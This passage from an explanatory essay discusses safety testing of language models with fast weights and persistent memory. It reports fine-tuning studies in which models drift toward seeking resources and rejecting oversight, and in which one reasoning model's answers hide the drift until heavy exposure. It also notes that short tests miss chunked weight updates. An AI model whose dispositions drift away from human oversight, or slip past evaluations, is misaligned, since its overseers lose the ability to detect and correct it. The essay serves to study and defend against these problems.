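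The model in *Route to Remember* also invented details, such as salaries and body weights, that nobody had given it. People can search written notes to confirm that they contain nothing about a salary, but they can't check the model's parameters this way. Memory stored in parameters is therefore harder to audit than memory stored as text, even when the model answers more questions correctly with it.

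*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports a negative result for a 4-billion-parameter Transformer and a 27-billion-parameter hybrid. The experiment updated each model's fast weights on a whole document, then let the model see only the last 2,000 tokens. The updates made little difference to performance on any task. On one set of 100 facts, recall was 80% with the facts in the prompt and 30% with the facts only in the weights.

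Memory states that last across episodes already exist, but current versions mostly store facts about earlier sessions, and not very reliably. No experiment has tested whether persistent memory makes training more likely to produce an optimizer. One could train otherwise identical models, some with memory that persists across episodes and some with memory that resets, on a task that rewards long-term planning, and look for learned search in both groups.

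### Testing a model whose weights change

Developers usually test a model before release and expect its weights to stay the same afterward. Inner-loop layers break this expectation, but the problem is manageable if their fast weights reset with every text. The fast weights then depend only on the slow weights and the text so far, so testers can recreate any state by running the same text again. Transformers with ordinary attention can also behave differently after a long prompt, though their weights don't change.

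Test length matters more for some of these layers. TTT-E2E and Universal Test-Time Training update their fast weights only at the end of each long chunk, so a safety test that used only conversations shorter than a chunk would never trigger an update and would cover only the starting weights. Testers would need texts long enough for many updates, with the key questions at the end. No published safety evaluation has compared such a model before and after its inner updates.

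Memories that persist between sessions are harder to test. Their state depends on everything a user has done with the model, so each user's copy gradually becomes a different model, and tests of the original become less informative about the copies. The closest evidence on how this could affect safety comes from fine-tuning, which changes a model's ordinary weights.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and then tested whether they sought extra resources, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. To estimate how much answers vary by chance, Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's answers and measured internal activity both shifted as the share of harmful advice rose.

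Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, behaved differently. Its internal activity shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice in its fine-tuning data rose, but at 75% its answers still looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, and they changed only at 90%. When Kaplan turned reasoning off, the same fine-tuned model's answers shifted steadily too. A test in one setting can therefore miss a change in the weights. Most of this model's sequence layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, but the drift came from fine-tuning, not from their inner loops, so the result doesn't show that fast weights cause drift.

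*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that fine-tuning examples with large gradients moved a model most towards its behaviour before safety training, while those with moderate gradients taught the new task with little loss of alignment. Titans also changes its memory most when the gradient is large. If a persistent memory worked the same way, its largest updates might be the ones most likely to weaken safety training. But Titans computes its gradient from a key-value loss, whereas fine-tuning uses a prediction loss, so the risk may not carry over.

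Kaplan's method could test this directly. Testers could save a copy of a persistent memory after weeks of ordinary use, then ask the original model and the changed model the same questions, with reasoning on and off. They could compare the difference between the two models' answers with the variation between two runs of the original. They could then erase the memory and repeat the test to see whether any change in behaviour disappears.
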